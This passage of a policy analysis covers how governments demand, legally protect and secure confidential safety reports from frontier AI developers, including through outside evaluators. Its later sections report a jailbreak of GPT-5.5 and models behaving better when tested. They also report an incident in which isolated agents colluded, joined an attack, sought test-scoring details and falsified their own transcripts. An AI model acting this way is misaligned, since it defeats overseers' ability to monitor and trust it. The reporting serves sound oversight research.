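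Deletion dates would have reduced the possible damage in the same case. Some of the personal details at risk in January 2024 had been held by the government since December 2015. SIFMA wants regulators and firms to agree in writing, before a transfer, on how long the regulator will keep the data. If they cannot set a date, they can set times to reconsider the question.

If the regulator deletes raw records, it can't consult them later. An official may want a two-year-old transcript because a model has just done something that its developer had ruled out. The regulator could keep the checkable report, delete the raw records once it has finished with them, and require the developer to preserve its own set. SB 53 and the EU Code already make developers keep certain documents for years. This arrangement works only if the regulator has the power to get the records back and can tell whether anyone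 has altered them. To detect changes, the regulator could keep just a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents.

Limits on onward sharing reduce the number of organisations with a copy, but they make it harder for an agency to consult specialists elsewhere in government. The benefit can also be lost if a second agency, unable to get a report from the first, asks the developer for it instead. SIFMA reported an average of 100 requests for information before a bank examination and 75 to 100 more during it, 25 percent of which duplicated requests from other agencies. A better rule would let a second agency read the first one's copy without taking its own, and would require a named official to approve each reader. That official would have to be available quickly, or the approval process could delay an urgent warning about a dangerous model.

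### Safer channels and stores

Keeping reports out of email is inexpensive and would have prevented much of the harm at the OCC. Citi's case suggests that a bank could manage without emailing its most sensitive material. But advisers told S&P Global that paper and flash drives were less efficient, and people can lose either. A portal is more convenient, but an intruder attacked the one the chemical plants used. After its own breach, the OCC had outside specialists examine the portals through which banks send it files, even though the intruder had come in through email.

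Isolated storage protects reports better, especially if they are encrypted and the keys are kept elsewhere. CISA's additional controls made it harder to move from one set of chemical plant files to another, which may be why the intruder got no further. In the strictest version, officials read reports on computers with no outside connection. They then cannot work from home or use ordinary online software to search thousands of transcripts, and it is harder for them to consult an expert in another city.

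The inconvenience of a secure reading room matters less for AI regulation than for bank regulation. The OCC exchanges files with about a thousand institutions and had 2,071 examiners in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). An AI regulator might receive its most sensitive documents from ten developers and need a few dozen people to read them. It could keep those documents in the reading room and the rest on its normal system.

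Access logs record who opened a file and when. By April 2025 the OCC had established which mailboxes, messages and attachments the intruder had accessed, so it knew where to look for damage. But logs do not stop a theft, and they give no early warning unless someone checks them. The OCC says it now continuously monitors all its network traffic for anomalies, and three outside firms are assessing its security. A small AI regulator would have to pay for similar work or rely on another agency, which would then also have access to the reports.

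Splitting a document helps when neither part is much use alone. A developer could send the regulator a list of open weaknesses that identifies each system only by a number, and a separate office could hold the key to the numbers. If each part has one holder and a 2 percent yearly chance of leaking, the chance that both leak within five years is about

0.096 × 0.096 ≈ 0.009

or just under 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single complete file. This again assumes independent leaks, so storing both parts on the same cloud account would largely defeat the purpose. The regulator also has to bring the parts together whenever it wants to judge how serious a weakness is, and that combined copy needs as much protection as the original. Splitting suits lists of weaknesses and names far better than test reports, where separating the score from the method would make both harder to understand.

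### Warning the developer after a breach

When these protections fail, a quick warning can still limit the damage. A developer that learns its security report has leaked can replace passwords, fix the listed flaws and change the guards' schedule. It can do little about a stolen training method except watch for copies.

US banks must report serious computer incidents to their regulators within 36 hours. In a joint statement in July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC accepted a 72-hour limit for warning banks about a significant breach of their confidential information. The 72 hours start only when the agency has reason to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects, which leaves room for delay. The OCC took weeks to work through its compromised emails. In its press release, the Federal Reserve described the limit as 72 hours after discovery, which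 would be much stricter.

An AI regulator could warn every developer whose reports were on the affected system, without waiting to learn which files the intruder had opened. Some warnings would prove unnecessary, and developers might pause their filings while the regulator investigated, as the banks did. But the regulator could at least warn them all within a day, since there would be perhaps ten developers.

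## What the law lets governments demand and keep secret

A US law already lets the government demand nearly any detail about a frontier model, but only for national defence, and Congress has to keep renewing the law. Once an agency holds a report, several statutes keep it from the public, though their exceptions differ a good deal. Companies' constitutional objections are strongest against rules that make information public. A duty to tell only the regulator is easier to defend, though companies can still challenge it.

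### The Defense Production Act's powers

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was based on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The section lets the government demand reports, inspect premises and take testimony, so it can require any level of detail, from an attestation to direct access. The proposal would have relied mainly on reports.

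Before using the section's powers, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. While California receives only summaries of a developer's tests, the developer would have a weak case for objecting that the state already has that data.

A company can also keep its original records where they are by giving the government a certified copy or agreeing with it on a statement of what the records contain. An agreed statement could suit a network diagram, because officials would learn what they need without storing the diagram, but the government has to accept the wording.

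Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine. The government can apply more pressure with a court order, because a company that defies one is in contempt of court.

### Does national defence cover AI safety?

Biden's order relied on wording Congress added in 2003 that extends the powers to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Opponents, including Republican members of Congress, accused his administration of using a law meant for production and emergencies as a general power to regulate software. No court has settled the dispute, because the proposed rule never took effect. LawAI thought a court challenge was unlikely in 2024, but the government could still have lost one.

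Whether section 705 authorises a reporting requirement probably depends on what the government asks. Questions about whether a weapons maker can rely on a model, or whether a foreign state could steal it, clearly concern national defence. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so questions about cyberattacks on power grids should also qualify. Questions about how a company handles staff complaints are harder to justify. A requirement to report every quarter indefinitely also looks more like regulation than a study, though section 705 does allow the President to require reports by regulation.

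The Act may matter for AI again. If the Super Intelligence Force wants a legal basis for its October 2026 demand that companies report runaway agents, section 705 is an obvious candidate because the President could use it without a new law.

### A power that keeps expiring

The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived it, first until the end of January 2026 and later until 30 September. In early September President Trump signed a stopgap budget law that extends the government's defence production authorities again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The law's funding provisions expire on 11 December 2026, and the extension of the Act may end on the same day.

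It is unclear whether section 705 would still apply in another lapse. Its text lets the President keep collecting information for two years after the Act ends. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions with no expiry date, and section 705 is not one of them. A developer that received a demand during a lapse could argue that the section had expired, along with its two-year extension.

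A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031. It passed its committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 but had no counterpart in the Senate by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would widen the definition of national defence to emphasise public health events, which might make it easier to justify questions about whether a model can help with pathogens. Until Congress passes this bill or a similar one, a permanent reporting duty would depend on a law that could expire between two quarterly reports.

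### Who may still see a confidential report

| Rule | What it protects | Who may still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Anything the President deems confidential or the company asks to keep confidential | Officials using the Act; others if the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence |
| Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information | Congress and, where no other law forbids it, other agencies |
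| Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets and other confidential business information held by federal staff | Anyone whom another law allows to receive it |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | State staff; for incident reports, also the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, source code, security interests, investigations | EU and national officials, experts who assist them, and some foreign regulators |

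Under section 705(d), a company can make its information confidential by asking. Officials may not then publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to report.

The exception could be useful if a test report described an unrepaired flaw in software that runs water plants, because the President could let officials warn the operators. But the clause does not require the government to tell the developer first or to hear its objections. It also does not provide for other public interests, such as consumer protection.

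The clause also does not specify whether officials who pass a report to another agency have "disclosed" it. A paragraph that Congress repealed in 1992 expressly barred officials from giving certain price-control records to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. A government lawyer could argue that Congress knew how to forbid such sharing and chose not to for other records.

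### Public records and federal employees

All three trade groups that commented on the 2024 proposal worried about the Freedom of Information Act. Its Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information it obtained from a company. For decades, most courts let agencies withhold commercial information only with proof that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

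The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. It left open whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

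Most of what a frontier developer would tell a regulator in private should meet this test. The trade groups still had good reason to want a promise of secrecy in the 2024 rule, because such a promise removes the doubt that the Court left. But a developer can hardly claim that a score is confidential after publishing it in a system card.

Exemption 4 has other limits. Since 2016 an agency may withhold information only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Lower courts have disagreed about whether this rule brings back the need to show commercial harm. The exemption also covers only information that the agency obtained from someone else, so it does not protect an official's own analysis except where it reveals the company's information. An agency cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to withhold anything from Congress.

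Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold business secrets but does not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Courts have held that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency that may withhold a developer's secret must usually do so unless another statute or a valid regulation authorises disclosure. The Act does not bind Californian officials. To place similar duties on outside companies, a federal agency generally has to write them into its contracts.

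### California and the EU

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, but the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, though they may still decide to share the reports.

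A report that California sends to a federal agency also becomes a federal record. Someone could then request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would need a federal exemption, most likely Exemption 4, to withhold it. A good sharing agreement would settle in advance who answers such requests and whether the developer is told about them.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they receive. Of these laws, it also comes closest to limiting how much detail governments can demand. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. Section 705, in contrast, lets the President demand whatever is "necessary or appropriate,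 in his discretion".

A developer could use Article 78 to resist a request for every transcript of a test if the AI Office had no realistic plan to read them. The argument would be much weaker against a request for the number of attempts or the scoring rule.

EU confidentiality rules allow a report submitted to the AI Office to be shared more widely in some cases. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate secrecy. Members of the public can also request documents under the EU's general law on access, but the institutions must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

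### When publishing a secret takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to register and sell them. Disclosing the data could destroy the company's property right in it.

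But the Court also asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the answer depended on when the company submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The company could mark trade secrets, and the agency could not disclose them | Yes |
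| From October 1978 | The agency could disclose most health and safety data | No |

A government that promises secrecy therefore takes on a financial risk. If California exempted incident reports from public records requests and then published one containing a trade secret, the developer would have a much better claim to compensation than if the law had provided for publication from the start. Section 705(d) falls between these two cases because it promises secrecy but has an exception that every company can read beforehand.

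Advance warning may not always be enough. Monsanto accepted the 1978 rules in return for a registration it wanted. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, as a benefit for which the government could demand property. California does not license frontier models, so a developer could argue that it gets nothing in exchange for its secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston accepted a similar claim from cigarette makers against a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish their ingredient lists.

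In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit sided with Oregon. It is the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states, so its view matters for SB 53. Oregon makes drug manufacturers explain large price increases to a state department, which publishes what they report. The department may not publish trade secrets unless the public interest requires it. The manufacturers argued that any use of this exception without payment would be a taking, but the court rejected their challenge to the exception as a whole. One judge, who dissented on another point, agreed because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a similar exception.

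By May 2020 manufacturers had submitted 1,112 reports to Oregon and claimed 4,865 trade secrets, an average of more than four per report. The department has never published any information that a company claimed as a trade secret. Companies will evidently label information a trade secret often if the label protects it, and officials may be reluctant to overrule them. An AI regulator that had to publish some of what it received could face the same problem.

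### When a report becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts apply tests of different strictness. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

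A California law required large social media platforms to report twice a year to the attorney general on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar content. The attorney general would publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that these reporting requirements probably made companies take positions on politically controversial questions, in categories the state had chosen. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirements would probably fail. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

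The court upheld Oregon's drug law because it treated the required reports as commercial speech and found that the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny. The reports contained economic information about particular products on the market. The dissenting judge accepted the duty to report plain facts, such as a drug's price and sales revenue, but objected to the duty to disclose pricing strategy. In his view, that disclosure was not commercial speech, and the duty could not survive strict scrutiny.

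The number of attempts in a test and the model's score are facts, even if the model is controversial. The EU's Code requires developers to explain why the remaining risk to society is acceptable, and that explanation is partly an opinion on a disputed question. If an American state copied the Code, a developer might therefore have a better constitutional argument against writing the explanation than against supplying the detailed results.

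### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train generative AI. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and published a short summary the next day. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague.

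In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013) while xAI's challenge to it proceeds. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had argued in generalities and had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its way of cleaning them distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. If California accepts the fairly general summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will find it hard to show that compliance would reveal a trade secret.

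Requiring little detail thus protects AB 2013 from the property claim. A law that made developers publish a checkable account of their training data would give readers much more information but be easier to challenge.

xAI came closer to winning on its compelled speech claim. Bernal found that it had shown a "distinct possibility" of success but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026). He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it helped people compare AI products before using them, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He left open whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also found the vagueness claim premature, and noted that xAI used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

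xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the most lenient test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Lawyers and campaigners on California's side expect the state to win, but even intermediate scrutiny would give companies more grounds to sue over such laws and delay them.

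In April 2026 xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The California appeal matters more for frontier AI reporting, because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would bind any federal trial court in California that hears a challenge to SB 53.

SB 53's public documents are in some ways easier to defend than AB 2013's summaries. Developers may remove trade secrets from the SB 53 documents, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve. But the consumer argument fits these documents less well. Someone choosing a chatbot may want to know what data its developer used, but SB 53 mainly protects people who might die in an attack or an accident, whether or not they use the product. California might have to persuade a court that information about catastrophic risk is still commercial speech, or that protecting the public justifies the law under a stricter test.

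### Do the same objections apply to a private report?

The property objection largely disappears if a developer tells only the regulator. The secret keeps its value as long as officials don't reveal it, and the developer can still exclude its rivals. The objection would return if officials misused the secret or published it after promising secrecy. If a hacker stole the report, the developer would suffer a similar loss but might struggle to get compensation, because *Monsanto* was about what the government itself does with a secret.

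A weaker form of the speech objection remains. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, who would keep them confidential. The judges appeared to agree at the hearing that this duty violated the First Amendment, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on 9th Circuit Court of Appeals Hearings*, and they later ruled that it probably did. They rejected the argument that confidentiality exempted the reports from the First Amendment.

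But the court's main concern was that the state was making businesses judge, and then restrict, lawful speech that the state disliked. The judges added that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might be acceptable. A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether its weights are safe from theft, seems much closer to that kind of duty. *What you don't know can hurt you*, Part of the Appeal's commentary on the Oregon drug case, similarly reads Ninth Circuit law as applying strict scrutiny to a duty to report to government only if it requires a political or ideological statement.

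A private report is in one respect harder to defend than a public one, because a state cannot easily claim that a report helps consumers choose if they never see it. The Oregon court relied on the fact that the drugs were on the market, but the reports on internal use that SB 53 requires may concern a model that nobody can buy. California would have to defend those reports as ordinary regulatory reporting, arguing that officials need them to protect the public.

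The government also needs to show that it uses what it collects. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule requiring charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The state had hardly used the lists to start investigations, could have requested them when needed, and had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on a public website. The case concerned donors' freedom of association, so it does not directly protect a company's test results. Still, a developer could cite it against a regulator that collected thousands of transcripts, read few of them and stored them badly. The argument would be weak against a short, checkable report that officials read for every new model.

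Vague requirements are as much a problem for private reports as for public ones, because a developer can face a penalty over either. A regulator can reduce the problem by issuing a template and answering questions before the deadline. It could then ask for clarification, as the Commerce Department planned to do, before treating an incomplete answer as a violation.

The Supreme Court may soon directly consider laws that require companies to report to regulators. The drug manufacturers have asked it to review the Oregon decision. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), they ask whether a duty to report to government should face only intermediate scrutiny when it aims to correct gaps in what others know about particular products, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can reasonably expect to keep any trade secrets. On 22 June 2026 the Court invited the federal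 government to give its view (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). If the justices take the case and side with the manufacturers, states may need stronger reasons for demanding confidential reports on AI as well as public ones.

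## Inspection and outside evaluation in place of written detail

An official can read a network diagram at a developer's office and learn much the same as from a copy, without the agency keeping a file that could be exposed in a later breach. A regulator can also test a model itself or rely on outsiders who work inside the company. The assurance the regulator gains depends on whom the developer admits, what those people can examine and what they may report afterwards.

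| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | What leaves the building | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Officials | Their notes | The developer shows only part of a file, or changes it later |
| Controlled reading room | Approved readers, who may not copy anything | Their notes | Reading is slow, and a sensitive fact can fit in a notebook |
| Government testing | Government testers | Their own results | The developer releases a different version, or the model behaves differently in tests |
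| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers on the developer's premises | A report, after the developer has removed secrets | The developer limits what they examine and publish |
| Licensed auditors | The auditors | A conclusion | The auditors want to keep a client, and officials cannot see their reasons |

### Reading without copying

The United States has used reading rooms for descriptions of possible chemical accidents. Under the Clean Air Act, plants had to file worst-case scenarios, including how far a toxic cloud might travel and how many people lived within its reach. Security officials feared that a searchable collection on the internet would help terrorists choose targets. In 1999 Congress exempted the scenarios from Freedom of Information requests, and a federal rule the next year provided for at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors with identification could read the scenarios for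 up to ten plants a month, plus those near their home or workplace, and could take notes but not make copies.

These limits barely affected people worried about a nearby plant, but they slowed anyone who wanted to compare thousands of plants. They offer less protection for frontier AI because there are so few developers. A ban on copying would still prevent a reader from taking away a thousand transcripts, but it would not prevent them from writing down the location of one unrepaired flaw.

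Nuclear power is a closer parallel for security reports. Operators submit a cybersecurity plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but federal rules let them keep the detailed procedures and supporting analysis at the plant, where inspectors can read them. An AI regulator could similarly receive a developer's security goal, main controls and test results in writing and read the network diagrams and access lists on site. US bank examiners may already read a bank's most sensitive documents at the bank.

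The nuclear inspectors work for the agency that licenses the plants, so an operator cannot end their visit at will. An official without such powers sees whatever the developer decides to show. Even an official with those powers should choose which files to open from a full index, because a developer that prepares a folder for the visit will include its best work.

### Government testers

A government that tests a model itself can learn what the model can do without the developer's transcripts, and it can keep its questions secret so that developers cannot train for them. The UK's AI Security Institute produced its results on Claude Mythos Preview this way. But testers need the developer's cooperation unless the law gives them access, as Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British testing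 bodies as voluntary.

In six hours of expert red-teaming, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method of getting past the model's safeguards in general, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. Although officials had tested the model, they therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards in the version customers would use worked. A right to test the version that the company will release, with enough time to do it, would have let the institute check this itself.

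A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. Apollo Research (2026), which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Realistic tests are hard to build. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make results meaningful outside the test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A government that only sends questions to a model cannot find out who can copy its weights.

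### Inside the developer's offices

Embedded evaluators can examine what a developer would never send out, such as source code or the systems that monitor its models. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to study how the company monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. An escort accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

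OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

These terms protected the company's secrets well. But they would work badly for a regulator unless officials could at least read the 61 pages, because a broad summary from an evaluator is no easier to check than one from a developer.

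### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of outsiders working with a developer's raw records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood describe what they could see, what changed between visits and what OpenAI removed.

On 29 July the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and a two-day visit. They would establish which models took part, what instructions the models had, what the models did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period the investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

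The outside evaluators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial record of messages that the AI agents had left for one another. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full record of the main message board. The evaluators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying that the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited the evaluators back.

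On the second visit, they measured how much was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI later found six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then offered a third visit with about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

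| Visit | Transcripts by the end | Result of tracing messages to their writers |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Not yet tried |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 messages on any subject |

For six of those 99 messages, they identified the probable writer but not the exact action. Some transcripts also ended early, so they estimated that the transcripts they had covered a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

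Regulators could copy this check with few resources. It requires a second record that the developer has not selected in the same way. Here, that record was the full list of messages. If OpenAI had provided only transcripts, the investigators might have had no way to notice that most were missing.

With the fuller data, they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be seeking information about how the test was scored. A search of all the transcripts found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

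On the third visit, they also discovered that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The attempts they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out more skilful ones. A regulator who demands raw records usually assumes that the software logged events correctly, but that assumption can be wrong if an AI system is able to alter its own log.

### What six days could not settle

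Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and accept OpenAI's attestation that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they noticed no sign of redaction. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators also could not read most of what they received. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

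The agreed scope excluded questions such as how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

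OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, along with some figures. The investigators state on the first page that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore judge roughly how much to worry about the cuts, which they could not do with the public summary of the monitoring review.

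The investigators published their report on 26 August, four weeks after they started, having changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted they had been aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

That admission is a good reason to trust the three investigators, but it doesn't justify relying on invitations. OpenAI could have refused both of the extra visits that turned an inconclusive draft into a useful report. An official with a legal right to the data would not have had to consider how the wording of a finding might affect the next invitation.

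### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October.

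The companies worried that an evaluator who had worked inside one developer would carry its secrets to another. They discussed having their own staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings, said that intellectual property and evidence about risk can overlap, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

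Both companies partly disputed the account. Anthropic told Reuters that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while establishing a working relationship with them. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have shifted away from strict control.

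The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. They wanted independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field.

The fear about rivals is reasonable, because an evaluator who has read one company's training code will still remember it when another company hires them. That justifies letting the developer remove secret facts, but not letting it approve the conclusions. Companies accepted this distinction when METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report* and wrote a private report for each. They decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

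Anthropic's exception for new firms is harder to defend. A firm that needs approval for its first report has a strong incentive to write one that will get it chosen to write another. The proposed ban on working for two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make it harder for them to compare developers.

Much of the dispute would no longer matter if evaluators could always send the full report to a regulator bound by secrecy. The developer would still have a say in what the public version included, and the regulator could see whether the cuts hid anything important.

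### The November pilots

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have published more about the terms of their agreements.

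| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they may examine | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests of behaviour, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What they may not publish | What employees tell them, unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
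| What they may say about limits | How redactions and refusals affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this and redactions affected their conclusions |

The safeguard in the last row keeps readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain an assessment's limits an essential part of the agreement. As a further safeguard, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and evaluators can take disagreements to it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is not a public authority.

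The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a similar ban would have covered most of that investigation.

Critics compared the terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it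 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves evaluators' staff and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Zvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

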